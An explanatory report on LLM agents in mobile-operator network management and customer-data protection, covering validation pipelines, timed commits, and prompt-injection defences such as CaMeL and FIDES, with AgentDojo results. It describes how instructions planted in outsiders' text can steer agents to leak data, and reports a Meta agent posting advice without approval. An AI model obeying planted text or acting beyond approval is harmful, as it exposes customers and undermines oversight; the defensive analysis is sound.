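Suppose the imaginary mobile operator connects to a neighbouring network at two sites, North and South. The two companies are peers, meaning they exchange traffic for their own customers without charge. One of the operator's customers is a university with its own address block. Traffic from the peer to the university arrives at North, where the link is nearly full. An engineer asks an agent to move this traffic to South.

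The operator doesn't control the peer's routers, but it can make them less likely to send traffic through North by changing its export policy, the rules that determine which routes it announces to a neighbour and in what form. The router at North announces 12 routes to the peer, eight for the operator's own address blocks and four for its customers'. Its export policy has three rules: announce the operator's own routes, announce its customers' routes, and deny everything else.

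Routers usually prefer a shorter path, other things being equal. The agent therefore makes the route through North look longer by adding a rule that repeats the operator's network number in the path for the university's block. While rewriting the policy, it leaves out the final "deny" rule.

This make of router announces a route that matches no rule, although some others refuse to. The draft would therefore offer the peer every route the operator knows, which is the full internet table of roughly a million routes. The peer pays nothing for traffic over this link, so its routers would probably prefer these routes to the ones it buys from a provider. Much of the peer's internet traffic would then arrive on a link that was already nearly full. If the peer limits the number of routes it accepts, its router might close the connection instead, and the operator would lose the link at North.

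The syntax check passes, because a policy without a final "deny" is perfectly legal. Next, validation software simulates the network with the draft in place and applies the operator's rule that a peer may receive only the operator's own routes and those of its customers. If *E* is the set of routes announced to the peer, *O* the operator's own routes and *C* its customers' routes, the rule is:

*E* ⊆ *O* ∪ *C*

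Before the change, *E* contains 12 routes and the rule holds. With the draft, it contains about a million, so the software rejects the draft and sends the agent a few of the offending routes as examples. The agent restores the missing line. In the second simulation, the router announces 12 routes, one with a longer path, and the draft passes.

A routing engineer reviews the request, the differences between the old and new policies, and the check results, then approves the exact text of the change. Any later edit cancels the approval. Once the change is approved, the commit system applies it as a timed commit, using a router login that the agent doesn't have.

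In a timed commit, the router saves its old configuration, switches to the new one and starts a timer, which NETCONF sets to ten minutes by default. If a confirming command arrives before the timer runs out, the new configuration stays. Otherwise the router restores the old one by itself, so this works even when the change has cut the engineers off from the router.

During the ten minutes, monitoring software checks that the router is announcing exactly 12 routes, that the university's traffic has moved to South and that no other customer's traffic has dropped. It sends the confirmation only if all three checks pass. The agent should not be able to send the confirmation, because it would then be approving its own work. Even after a rollback, a mistake can affect traffic for several minutes while other networks process the corrected routes.

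This change affects one router, so it needs little staging. For a policy that 200 routers share, the commit system would update one router first, wait, and then update the rest in increasingly large groups.

The record contains both drafts, the failed check, the approval and the traffic measurements. If the university complains a week later, an engineer can see what changed and why. *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2026) proposes common data models for these exchanges between agents and operators. It is an Internet-Draft that expires on 31 August 2026, so it is a source of ideas and not a standard.

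### What a network verifier computes

A network verifier, such as the open-source program Batfish, runs the simulation in this example. It reads every router's configuration and a map of the links from files, so it needs no connection to the live routers. It translates these files into one model, regardless of the routers' manufacturers. Then it simulates the routers exchanging routes until nothing changes, and calculates each router's resulting forwarding table.

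From those tables, the verifier can work out what would happen to any packet. Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, use Batfish to check four kinds of property:

- Reachability: traffic from a given router can reach a given address block.
- Isolation: it cannot.
- Waypointing: it always passes through a particular router on the way, for example one next to a firewall.
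- Load balancing: it spreads over a given number of paths.

If its model of the network is right, a verifier can prove that no packet from the guest Wi-Fi can reach the billing system, whereas a ping test shows only that one packet got through at one moment.

The missing "deny" rule would violate none of the four properties, because they all concern forwarding inside the operator's network. The rule's absence would change the routes that the peer's routers receive, but the operator's own routers would choose the same paths as before, at least until the extra traffic arrived. An operator that checked forwarding alone would approve the faulty policy, so it also has to check the routes it announces to each neighbour.

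### Agents in production at Meta and Alibaba

Zhang and colleagues find that network systems use LLMs in three ways, which differ in how close the model's work comes to the live network.

| Pattern | What the LLM does | What changes the network | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant for operators | Diagnoses faults or drafts configurations | People and existing systems, after review | In production for diagnosis; mostly prototypes for configuration |
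| Workflow agent | Plans and runs a procedure with approved tools | The tools, within their permissions and after checks | In production at Meta; otherwise mostly prototypes |
| Controller-centred design | Translates a request into goals and limits for a solver or controller | The controller, after validation | Mostly benchmarks and prototypes |

In a controller-centred design, the model might turn the engineer's request to relieve North into an instruction to keep every link below 80% of its capacity. A conventional solver would then calculate the routes. The model could still set the wrong goal, but it could not write a faulty export policy because it would not write policies.

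Meta's Confucius is the main example of a workflow agent in production. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin et al., 2025) reports that it had run for two years and that Meta's teams had built more than 60 applications on it. Confucius represents each job as a graph of steps with no loops, so the job has a definite order and end. It uses Meta's existing management tools and network validation methods, and adds its own validation framework to catch changes that break something that used to work.

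According to Zhang and colleagues, Confucius verifies a workflow before any operation that may change the network, and the agent has no authority to commit changes. It still scores highest for delegated control among the LLM-driven systems in their comparison. Its two years of operation are good evidence that the design is practical at a very large company, but they don't show how often the validation had to stop a bad change.

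Alibaba Cloud's BiAn helps operators find the faulty device when something in the network breaks. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks*, one incident can set off hundreds of alerts on each of many devices. The monitoring system picks about six suspect devices. BiAn's agents summarise each suspect's alerts and analyse them according to the operators' written procedures. When the result is unclear, they also consider how the devices are connected and which alerts came first. Within 30 seconds, BiAn gives the operators a ranked list with explanations, and the operators decide what to do.

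The developers tested BiAn on 357 real incidents in which engineers later confirmed the faulty device. BiAn ranked that device first in 95.5% of cases, compared with 86.3% for an existing tool that picks the device with the most alerts, so it made about two-thirds fewer errors. In ten months of live use, BiAn reduced the time operators needed to find the root cause by 20.5%, and by 55.2% in high-risk incidents. Each analysis costs about 18 cents.

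XiHe, a newer system, gives similar results. It has assisted with more than 3,000 incidents at a cloud provider over 12 months, and operators found root causes 25.8% faster with it, according to a paper listed in *Program Details*, the programme of ACM SIGCOMM's August 2026 networking research conference. The developers of both systems measured their own work, but the gains are plausible, and neither system needed authority to change anything.

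The same programme describes a use of LLMs further from the live network. AliYANG manages the configuration of hundreds of thousands of devices through a common model that hides the differences between manufacturers. Its developers use an LLM to help extend the model and write the code that translates it for each make of device. Engineers can test this code thoroughly before the system relies on it, and they need to, because an error could affect every device of a given make.

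### How well models repair configurations

Models have done less well when tested on writing configurations themselves. NetConfEval, an early benchmark from 2024, used tasks that are small by current standards. Protogeros and colleagues say that earlier benchmarks also judged answers by indirect signs, such as similarity to a reference text or a successful ping, which don't guarantee that a configuration works.

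The researchers at ETH Zürich released their own benchmark, Cornetto, in April 2026. Real configurations are secret, so they generate plausible healthy networks and add faults from a library of 27 types, usually several at once and up to eight. The 231 resulting problems cover networks of 20 to 754 nodes. The model receives the network map, the broken configurations and a list of the properties that no longer hold. It must name the misconfigured routers, explain the cause and write a repair.

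Batfish then simulates the repaired network. The benchmark records what proportion of the broken properties the repair restored and whether it broke any working ones.

The best of nine models completely repaired 25% of the networks. Models restored up to 60% of the lost behaviour on average, did worse in large networks and often introduced new faults. The test is hard, since engineers rarely face eight independent mistakes at once, and models released since April would probably score higher. The more lasting lesson is that a repair can fix the reported symptom and break something else, which an engineer who checks only that symptom will miss. Protogeros and colleagues recommend formally verifying each repair before anyone applies it, as in the export example.

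### What the checks miss

Even very useful validation can let errors through. Suppose 5% of an agent's drafts contain a harmful error and the checks catch 95% of those. Then one draft in 400 is harmful and passes the checks. At 40 drafts a day, that is one every ten days, before any human review. A better model won't necessarily reduce this rate much, because the errors it avoids may mostly be ones the checks would have caught.

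Checks miss some errors because nobody wrote down the requirement. Perhaps the university's traffic came in through North because its backup line runs through South, and the university wanted to stay connected if either site failed. After the move, one power failure at South could cut off both lines, yet the change passes every check because no rule mentions the backup line.

One remedy is to infer requirements from the current network, as Cornetto does by listing the properties that the healthy network satisfies and treating all of them as the specification. An operator could do the same before each change and have an engineer account for every property the change would alter. This would treat some accidental features of the current configuration as requirements, and it wouldn't reveal that two lines depend on one building.

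*MeshAgent* (Zhou, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) extracts constraints from sample requests, then uses them to guide the model and to check its output. This improved accuracy in three network management applications, but the constraints will probably miss any requirement that doesn't appear in the samples.

Other errors pass because the simulated network differs from the real one. In the export example, if the engineers left out the routes the operator receives from the rest of the internet, the faulty policy would announce only the same 12 routes and pass. They can prevent this by loading a recent copy of the received routes, or by having the verifier search for any possible route that the policy would wrongly let through. Verifiers also don't support every protocol and feature, so a clean result may cover only part of a configuration.

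A verifier also assumes that routers follow their configuration, but router software has bugs. GhostBuster, another system in the ACM SIGCOMM programme, monitors running routers and checks whether the BGP messages they send could have resulted from the ones they received. It found previously unknown bugs in production routers. In simulated networks, it detected over 60% of the bugs and raised no false alarms. Such a tool can detect a faulty router only after the router has misbehaved, so it complements the checks made before a change.

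### Approvals that go out of date

An approved change can also become wrong before the system carries it out. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) gives the example of a radio network where several automatic controllers share equipment. One controller plans to switch off a radio carrier to save energy, assuming that traffic will stay low. Before it does, another controller predicts a rise in traffic and requests more capacity. Both decisions are reasonable, but together they could leave users without enough capacity.

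The paper represents a decision as an action together with the assumptions and dependencies that make it acceptable. The energy decision is valid at time *t*₀ but invalid at *t*₁, although neither the decision nor the model behind it has changed. At *t*₁, a separate assurance layer could modify the action, for example by reducing the carrier's power instead of switching it off. It could also delay or reject the action, or roll it back if it has already happened.

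Routing has the same problem. Say the link at South can carry 10 Gbit/s and is carrying 5 when the engineer approves the university's move. The move would add 3, for a total of 8. Twenty minutes later, a traffic controller shifts 3 Gbit/s of other traffic onto the link. If the commit system now applies the approved change, the link needs to carry 11 Gbit/s and starts dropping packets.

To prevent this, the proposal can include the assumption that South carries no more than 6 Gbit/s before the move. The commit system measures the link immediately before applying the change, finds 8 Gbit/s and sends the proposal back. It should also refuse the change if anyone has edited the router's configuration since the simulation. Ameur and colleagues describe a standard sequence for automated requests that reconciles conflicts before activation, but a conflict can still arise between that step and the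 change.

A digital twin, a continuously updated simulation of the live network, makes such rechecks easier but doesn't replace them. Belter and Głąbowski point out that using a twin to predict what an action would do is different from deciding whether the action should go ahead under current conditions.

Their radio scenario is an illustration, and they present the assurance layer as an initial design for further research. Two problems remain unsolved. Software can recheck only the assumptions that somebody has identified, and these are hard to identify when a neural network makes the decision. Rechecking also takes time, and some radio controllers have to act within 10 milliseconds, though the delay matters less for a routing change that has already waited 20 minutes for an engineer.

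### The Rogers outage of July 2022

On 8 July 2022, Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecoms companies, lost its mobile, home phone and internet services for about a day. The failure affected more than 12 million customers and prevented many from calling 911. No LLM was involved, but the mistake closely resembles the one in the export example.

The consultancy Xona Partners reviewed the outage for Canada's telecoms regulator, the CRTC, in *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability Following the 8 July 2022 Outage* (2024). During the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade to Rogers' core network, staff removed a filter from the distribution routers, which connect the core to the rest of the network. Without the filter, these routers sent the core routers more routing information than they could process. The core routers had no overload limit and crashed within minutes.

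Rogers had rated the whole upgrade as high risk. After the earlier phases succeeded, its risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating for the sixth phase to low, so Rogers removed the filter without the close scrutiny and laboratory testing that such a change normally gets. But the earlier successes were weak evidence that this phase was safe, because those phases had not removed this filter. An operator would make the same mistake if it let an agent change route filters because the agent's last 50 changes to something else had gone well.

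Rogers' management network depended on the core that had failed. Engineers could not reach the routers or read their error logs, and many engineers relied on Rogers phones that no longer worked. They needed about 14 hours to find the cause.

The safeguards in the proposal pipeline would have been just as useful here. A simulation with realistic routes could have shown the flood before it happened, and applying the change to one distribution router first might have limited it. With a timed commit, the distribution routers would have restored the filter automatically after a few minutes, although the crashed core routers might still have needed help to recover. A limit on the number of routes the core routers accept would have protected them from a bad change, whoever made it. Engineers also need a way into the routers that doesn't pass through the network they are repairing.

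For this reason, an operator should send every routing change through the same pipeline, whether an engineer, a script or an agent wrote it. That also makes the pipeline easier to justify, since it is worth building even if the agents prove disappointing.

### When an agent may apply changes itself

Approval takes time, and delaying a small, reversible change may do more harm than the change could. Automatic repair already works on a large scale. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba report that, in a typical week, predefined rules resolve 2,377 anomalies in the company's network and leave 202 incidents for people. The case for giving an LLM agent limited authority to execute repairs is strongest for some of those 202 incidents, where no rule fits but the repair may be familiar, such as taking a faulty router out of service.

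In one of Alibaba's incidents, a failing router caused heavy packet loss in a data centre, and engineers took 22 minutes to isolate it. They spent almost 19 of those minutes finding the router and less than four confirming the diagnosis and isolating the router. When the developers later replayed the incident, BiAn identified the router in 28 seconds. An agent that only gives advice could therefore have saved most of the time. Giving the agent authority to isolate the router would have saved at most a few more minutes.

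BiAn's accuracy falls below 90% in high-risk incidents, so an agent that acted on its first choice would isolate the wrong device in more than one in ten of them, when the network has little capacity to spare. Wang and colleagues note that applying a repair to the wrong device is tolerable in most cases. That is an argument for letting an agent act when a wrong choice would be tolerable, provided conventional software confirms this each time.

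A reasonable candidate is moving traffic off one internal link that shows a rising number of errors. The agent would choose the link, and a controller would raise that link's cost so that routers prefer other paths. An operator could allow this without individual approval on the usual terms of limited execution, provided that the agent reads no text from outsiders and these further conditions hold:

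- The change affects one link or one site. Conventional software confirms, immediately beforehand, that the remaining links can carry the traffic.
- No other controller can change the same setting at the same time.
- The change reverts by itself unless separate monitoring software confirms that it worked.
- The agent has done the same task at the proposal-only level, on real faults, and engineers have compared its choices with their own.

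This list excludes export policies and route filters between networks, because a mistake there spreads to other companies' routers within minutes and the operator can't order those companies to undo it.

Permission should also lapse when the agent changes. Zhang and colleagues warn that updating a model, prompt or workflow can improve one task and damage another, so the evidence that justified the agent's authority may no longer apply. After any such update, the agent should only make proposals until it passes the same comparison again.

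## Protecting customer data: what an agent may read and where it may send it

Commit authority can stop a bad route but not a leak of customer data, so an operator also has to control what an LLM agent reads and where its output can go.

### The three conditions for theft

An attacker can use an agent to steal data when the agent can read private data, takes in text that outsiders can write, and can send information out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) named this combination. The ability to send information out is easy to overlook because a tool that loads an image or displays a link can send data to an outsider, just as an email tool can. In the weeks before the post, researchers had reported the problem in products from Microsoft, GitHub and GitLab. Vendors usually fixed such cases by blocking the route the data took out, because nobody could make a model reliably ignore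 planted instructions.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes as well as messages. An agent that needs all three should not work on its own, and a person or some other reliable check has to validate what it does.

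| What the operator removes | Why the theft fails | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The agent has nothing worth stealing | An outsider gets the agent to send spam or make a harmful change |
| Outsiders' text | No attacker can direct the agent | The agent sends data to the wrong place by mistake |
| The way out | The data stays inside the company | A false summary misleads staff, or data reaches employees who shouldn't see it |

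The rule applies to a whole session because whatever the model has read stays in its context. Meta does allow an agent to switch during a session. For example, it could browse the web and then turn to internal systems, provided the operator cuts off its external communication before the switch and doesn't restore it.

Customer service is hard to secure because the agent must read customers' messages, access private data such as bills, and send replies outside the company. A reply does no harm if it contains only the recipient's own data, so the best option is to limit the agent's access to that customer's data.

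### A billing dispute in two designs

Suppose a customer of the imaginary mobile operator logs in, opens a chat and disputes a £42 roaming charge on the November bill.

In design A, the agent has a database login and writes its own queries to a table of 10 million subscribers. Its instructions are to look only at the current customer's record. In design B, the agent can call one function, "get_disputed_charge", which doesn't accept a customer number. The server takes the number from the session that the identity service has authenticated. The function returns seven fields: the bill's date, total and tariff, and the charge's date, type, country and amount.

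| If someone subverts one session | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers exposed | 10 million | 1 |
| Values exposed, at 40 fields per record in the table | 400 million | 7 |
| Customer logins needed to reach everyone | 1 | 10 million |

The one customer exposed in design B is normally the person in the chat, who could read the same seven values on the bill.

Design A fails even though every query uses a valid login. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take. Microsoft advises designers to assume that text planted by an attacker, or a mistake by the model, can make the agent do anything a user could ask of it. In design A, that includes reading the whole table.

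Design B depends entirely on the link between the session and the customer number. If a bug attaches the wrong session, the agent shows a customer a stranger's bill, even without an attack. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reports that Meta employees feared, but had not established, that Muse, the company's personal agent, could be mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data. An operator can test for this fault by running thousands of simultaneous chats for dummy customers and checking that each one returns only its own customer's bill.

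Two details make design B safer. The charge type comes from a fixed list, so a company that bills through the operator can't plant text in it. The chat window shows replies as plain text, without images or links composed by the model. If the charge looks wrong, the agent opens a dispute, and billing software or a member of staff decides on the refund.

### Limits on what an agent can read

Functions tied to one customer, as in design B, should be the first choice. They don't help if someone has taken over the customer's account. An agent that has to look at many customers, for example to find errors in a new tariff, needs other limits instead.

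With row-level rules, the database adds a condition to every query from a particular login. A query for all accounts might then return only those with an open dispute, even if the model wrote the query. The agent may still see every column in those rows unless the operator restricts columns too. Administrators bypass the rules by default, as do table owners in some databases, so an agent should never have their logins. If the rule reads the customer number from a session setting, the agent must not be able to change that setting.

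Masking hides part of a value, such as all but the last three digits of a phone number. Replacement tokens are random codes that stand in for whole values, while a separate service keeps the list that links each code to a customer. An agent can then see that customer C-7719 has complained three times without learning who that is. The codes should be random because if they were calculated from phone numbers by a publicly known formula, a computer could find the number behind a code by trying every possible number. Neither method reliably removes a name that someone typed into a comment. Both also leave patterns visible, so if only one customer in a village has a rare tariff, that customer may be easy to recognise.

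Location and call records belong in separate stores with their own logins and encryption keys, and a billing agent should have no way to reach them. A mistake in the billing rules then can't expose a customer's movements in detail. However, the country field in design B still shows which country the customer was in on a given day, and an itemised bill still lists the numbers they called.

The last limit should cap how many different customers an agent can read about, both per session and per day across all sessions. With a cap of 100 customers per session, one subverted session in design A would expose 100 people instead of 10 million. The daily cap is needed because an attacker who held 5,000 successful chats a day could otherwise still copy the whole table in 20 days. No cap helps when exposing a single record, such as the address of someone hiding from a violent partner, is enough to cause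 the harm.

People can also use an agent's permitted answers to work out data the agent was never allowed to read. Suppose an agent may report average bills only for groups of at least ten. The November bills for a company's 20 phones average £41, a total of £820. Without one employee's phone, the other 19 average £40, a total of £760, so that employee's bill was £60. Both answers follow the rule, so checking each one separately can't prevent the leak. Rounding the averages or adding small random errors makes the calculation less exact, and fixed weekly reports prevent people from choosing the groups.

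In the UK and the EU, data-protection law requires an operator to have a specified purpose for using personal data and to use only the data that purpose requires. A narrow function for each purpose therefore fits the law better than a general database login. Separate rules for electronic communications restrict the use of call and traffic records to people working under the operator's authority on listed activities, such as billing, customer enquiries and fraud detection. Each function should therefore have a recorded purpose, and a sales agent shouldn't have access to a billing agent's transcripts by default. The transcripts also contain copies of customer data, so they need a deletion date.

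### CaMeL: plan first, read later

Some jobs need all three of Willison's ingredients. Suppose a billing employee asks an agent to email the customer in dispute 5501 their November bill, using the address in the customer's letter. The letter is text from an outsider, the bill is private, and the email can carry data outside the company. Information-flow control handles such jobs by tracking where each piece of data came from and checking that history before the agent uses a tool.

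CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates planning from reading. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, one model sees only the employee's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. A second, "quarantined" model reads untrusted text but has no tools. For the billing request, the plan might be:

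```
letter  = get_letter(5501)
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the email address", letter)
bill    = get_bill(5501, "November")
send_email(to=address, attachment=bill)
```

An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the plan line by line. For every value, it records the source and who may read it:

1. The letter comes from an outsider.
2. The address derives from the letter, so it counts as an outsider's text too.
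3. The bill comes from the billing system, and only the customer and the billing team may read it.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter applies the operator's rule that the recipient must be allowed to read the attachment. If the address matches one on file for this customer, the email goes out. Otherwise the interpreter stops and asks the employee.

Text planted in the letter can change the address but can't add a step, because the first model finishes the plan before any model reads the letter. Willison proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023, but without the tracking. Google DeepMind's researchers pointed out that without it, an attacker could steal a document just by changing the address.

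The planning model never receives the letter or the bill, so an operator could use a supplier's large cloud model for planning and a smaller model on its own servers to read customers' letters.

CaMeL requires a lot of preparation. Somebody has to write rules for every tool and keep them up to date. If the rules are too strict, employees get so many approval requests that they start agreeing to everything. The planning model also has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so the tool's description must specify the format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents and restricts what they can send each other, treats this as a modest, one-time job.

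Old billing systems may pose a bigger problem if an agent can use them only by clicking through screens. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for agents that operate a computer contained 41 tool calls on average, compared with about five on an ordinary benchmark. It is much easier to plan and write rules for a narrow function than for a screen.

### FIDES: labels instead of a fixed plan

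FIDES, from Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop instead of fixing a plan in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both are, and its permitted readers are the people on both lists:

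readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

For example, if the customer and the billing team may read a bill, and the billing and fraud teams may read a case note, only the billing team may read a summary of both.

Ordinary software then checks two rules before each tool call:

- A tool with real consequences may run only if everything that influenced the call is trusted.
- Data *x* may go to a set of recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ readers(*x*).

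If an operator used only the confidentiality rule, planted text could still trigger harmful actions that disclose nothing, such as cancelling a contract. With only the integrity rule, an employee's trusted but careless request could send a bill to the wrong person.

On their own, these rules would block much legitimate work, because once the model has read an untrusted letter, everything it does next counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the letter in memory and shows the model only a name for it, such as "#letter_1". The model can pass that name to another tool or have an isolated model answer a question about the letter's contents.

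An operator's policy can let the main model read and act on a yes-or-no answer, because one bit of information is too little to carry the planted instruction that a free-text answer could contain. If the question is whether the letter disputes a roaming charge, planted text can still produce the wrong answer, but it can only switch the agent between two steps that the operator has already accepted.

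Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), data from an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public, so a programmer who forgets to label the billing database loses both protections without noticing. Microsoft has asked users whether the default should be stricter. It should be for customer data, and an operator can enforce this itself by refusing to connect any unlabelled tool.

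### Systems from 2026

TACIT, from the Swiss university EPFL, is described in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and does most of its checking before anything runs. The agent writes each step as a short Scala program, and the compiler rejects programs that could leak data. Customer data would arrive in a sealed container. The agent's program can transform the contents, for instance by calculating a total, but only with functions that have no side effects, such as writing a file or contacting a server. The result stays sealed until someone with permission opens it.

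This check covers every possible input and holds even if an attacker controls the cloud model. Planted text can still influence the agent, though, and the compiler won't stop the agent from misusing a permitted action. The developers found that models could write such programs with no significant loss in task performance.

Other systems give up the firm guarantee to complete more tasks. The system in *Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses a statistical classifier for most tool calls and an LLM to judge the remaining 3.1%. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, places Agent-Sentry in the same family as CaMeL and FIDES because it also tracks whether untrusted sources have influenced a sensitive action. The classifier and the LLM can both be wrong, so Agent-Sentry reduces the risk of an attack but doesn't rule it out.

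### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually compare these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and a set of attacks that plant instructions in the data the agent reads. For each defence, researchers measure how often the attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes.

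The rows are only roughly comparable. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *AutoDojo* (2026) covers newer models but only three of the four settings. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Agent-Sentry* each compare CaMeL with a rival system their own authors built, and *Agent-Sentry* also uses a second benchmark.

| Design | Figures from | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
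|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, GPT-4o | Costa and colleagues | 152 | 70–99%, depending on the setting |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | Costa and colleagues | None | 41–59%, depending on the setting |
| No defence, GPT-5.4-mini | *AutoDojo* | 6.9% | 77% |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.4-mini | *AutoDojo* | 1.8% | 53% |
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 30% |
| CaMeL | *Agent-Sentry* | 0.7% | 31% |
| Agent-Sentry | *Agent-Sentry* | 5.7% | 95% |

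CaMeL and FIDES stop nearly all the attacks, but agents that use them leave many tasks unfinished. It is uncertain how many tasks CaMeL leaves unfinished. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives its original completion rate as 67%, more than twice what the developers of rival systems measured. Part of the difference probably comes from the models used. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 cases in which CaMeL blocked the attack but left the task undone. In 84% of them, the model's program made no more than two tool calls, typically fetching the data and then stopping. A model that writes complete programs more reliably should complete more tasks.

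FIDES also improved with a better model, completing 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, an early reasoning model. Current models are much stronger than either, so these figures probably understate what the designs can do today.

Some of the loss is intentional, because FIDES is designed to block many tasks that depend on the content of the data, such as reading a file and following the instructions in it. Costa and colleagues found that 44% of the banking tasks are of this kind. Billing work has similar tasks, so an operator should expect an agent to pass a request like "do whatever the customer asks in this letter" to a person.

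CaMeL is also slow. In the *Agent-Sentry* comparison, it took 26.6 seconds per run, while Agent-Sentry took 4.3. The delay would annoy a customer waiting in a chat but hardly matters for letters that the agent processes overnight.

Agent-Sentry completed 95% of tasks, but at its measured rate an attacker who can try 100 times would succeed about six times. Willison calls blocking 95% of attacks a failing grade in web security. That is the right standard for customer data, since a leak is permanent and an unfinished task only delays an employee by a few minutes. SecureClaw may be a reasonable compromise for less sensitive data, since it completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks and few attacks succeeded.

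A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is weak evidence that a defence works. In the *AutoDojo* tests, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, with no defence in place. Attackers who adapt to a defence are a harder test. The main reason to prefer CaMeL or FIDES is the guarantee they provide.

### What the guarantee covers

FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy. If two versions of a company's data differ only in their secrets, running the same sequence of tool calls on each must have effects that look the same to an outsider. This means the tool calls themselves don't copy any secret to a place where the outsider can see it.

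The definition compares the same sequence of steps on both versions, so it doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from the agent's choice of steps. If an agent sends reminders only to customers who owe money, anyone who sees that a reminder went out learns that its recipient owes money. That reveals only one bit, but 24 yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one customer among 10 million, because 2²⁴ is about 16.8 million. The guarantee also doesn't cover the timing and length of messages. Costa and colleagues explain that closing all these gaps would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action after an agent has read something confidential. Capping the number of yes-or-no answers per session is more practical.

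The guarantee also assumes that the labels are correct. In the FIDES tests, the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. An operator can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. If it marks the "company name" field in its customer records as trusted, but customers can edit that field, the software will enforce the policy as written and trust whatever a customer enters there.

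CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's request as trusted, which is a more serious problem for customer service. That trust is reasonable when a billing employee asks for help with a letter, but in a customer chat the request comes from an outsider, and a fraudster's request would produce a plan that serves the fraudster. The confidentiality rules would still apply, but the protection against planted instructions would not. TACIT's protection against leaks doesn't depend on a trusted request. An operator using CaMeL or FIDES should use functions like the one in design B for customer chats and keep information-flow control for staff who work with outsiders' documents.

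Finally, none of these systems checks whether an answer is true. Text in a letter could make the isolated model return an empty or misleading summary without breaking any rule, and an employee might act on it.

### The data exposure at Meta in March 2026

Sensitive data was exposed inside Meta because an employee trusted an agent's answer. According to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval.

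The advice was wrong, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). The colleague followed it, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson confirmed the incident to The Information but said that "no user data was mishandled". Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) adds that there was reportedly no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, and that an employee said other security issues had contributed to the severity.

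No attacker was involved, and there are no reports that data left the company, so the Rule of Two might not have prevented the exposure. The agent didn't need access to the exposed data, because a person made the change. Requiring approval before the agent posted might have helped, but only if the engineer had spotted the mistake.

A check on the change itself would have been more reliable. Changes to the rules on who can read customer data should go through the same pipeline as changes to a route filter, with software that tests who would gain access. An operator can also create a test account with no right to see customer data and have a program use it to try to read dummy records every minute. If an attempt succeeds, the program can raise an alarm and restore the previous rules, which would cut an exposure like Meta's from two hours to a few minutes.

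## Human approval: which changes need it and how much it catches

Automatic checks compare a proposed change with written rules. A person can also judge whether the change serves its purpose and is well timed. For example, a verifier might confirm that moving a university's traffic to another link breaks no routing rule, but an engineer might know that the university is holding online exams that morning.

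Human approval adds little where software can check a change better. For example, nobody can tell by reading a route filter what it will do to a million routes. An approver also can't stop a leak of data that the agent read while drafting the change. Nor can approval replace the enforcement point, because a person may make an exception under time pressure or after hearing a convincing story.

### How much review costs and catches

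As an illustration, suppose an operator's agents produce 400 proposals a day and an engineer needs six minutes to review each one. Review then takes 40 hours a day, or five hours each for eight engineers. Suppose also that 0.5% of the proposals, or two a day, are harmful.

| Safeguards | Harmful changes that go live per day | Roughly one every |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who catch 70% | 0.6 | 2 days |
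| Automatic checks that remove 90%, no reviewers | 0.2 | 5 days |
| The same checks, then reviewers who catch 70% of the rest | 0.06 | 17 days |
| The same checks, then reviewers who catch 20% of the rest | 0.16 | 6 days |

The figure of 0.06 assumes that the two safeguards are independent, so that reviewers catch 70% of the harmful proposals the checks miss, the same share as for any others. But errors that pass the checks are often harder to see, and the same missing information can mislead both the checks and the reviewers. If the network map omits a backup line, neither the software nor an engineer reading its output will detect that the line matters. Reviewers may also be less careful when they see that every check has passed. On the other hand, people may be unusually good at spotting bad timing, which the checks don't test for.

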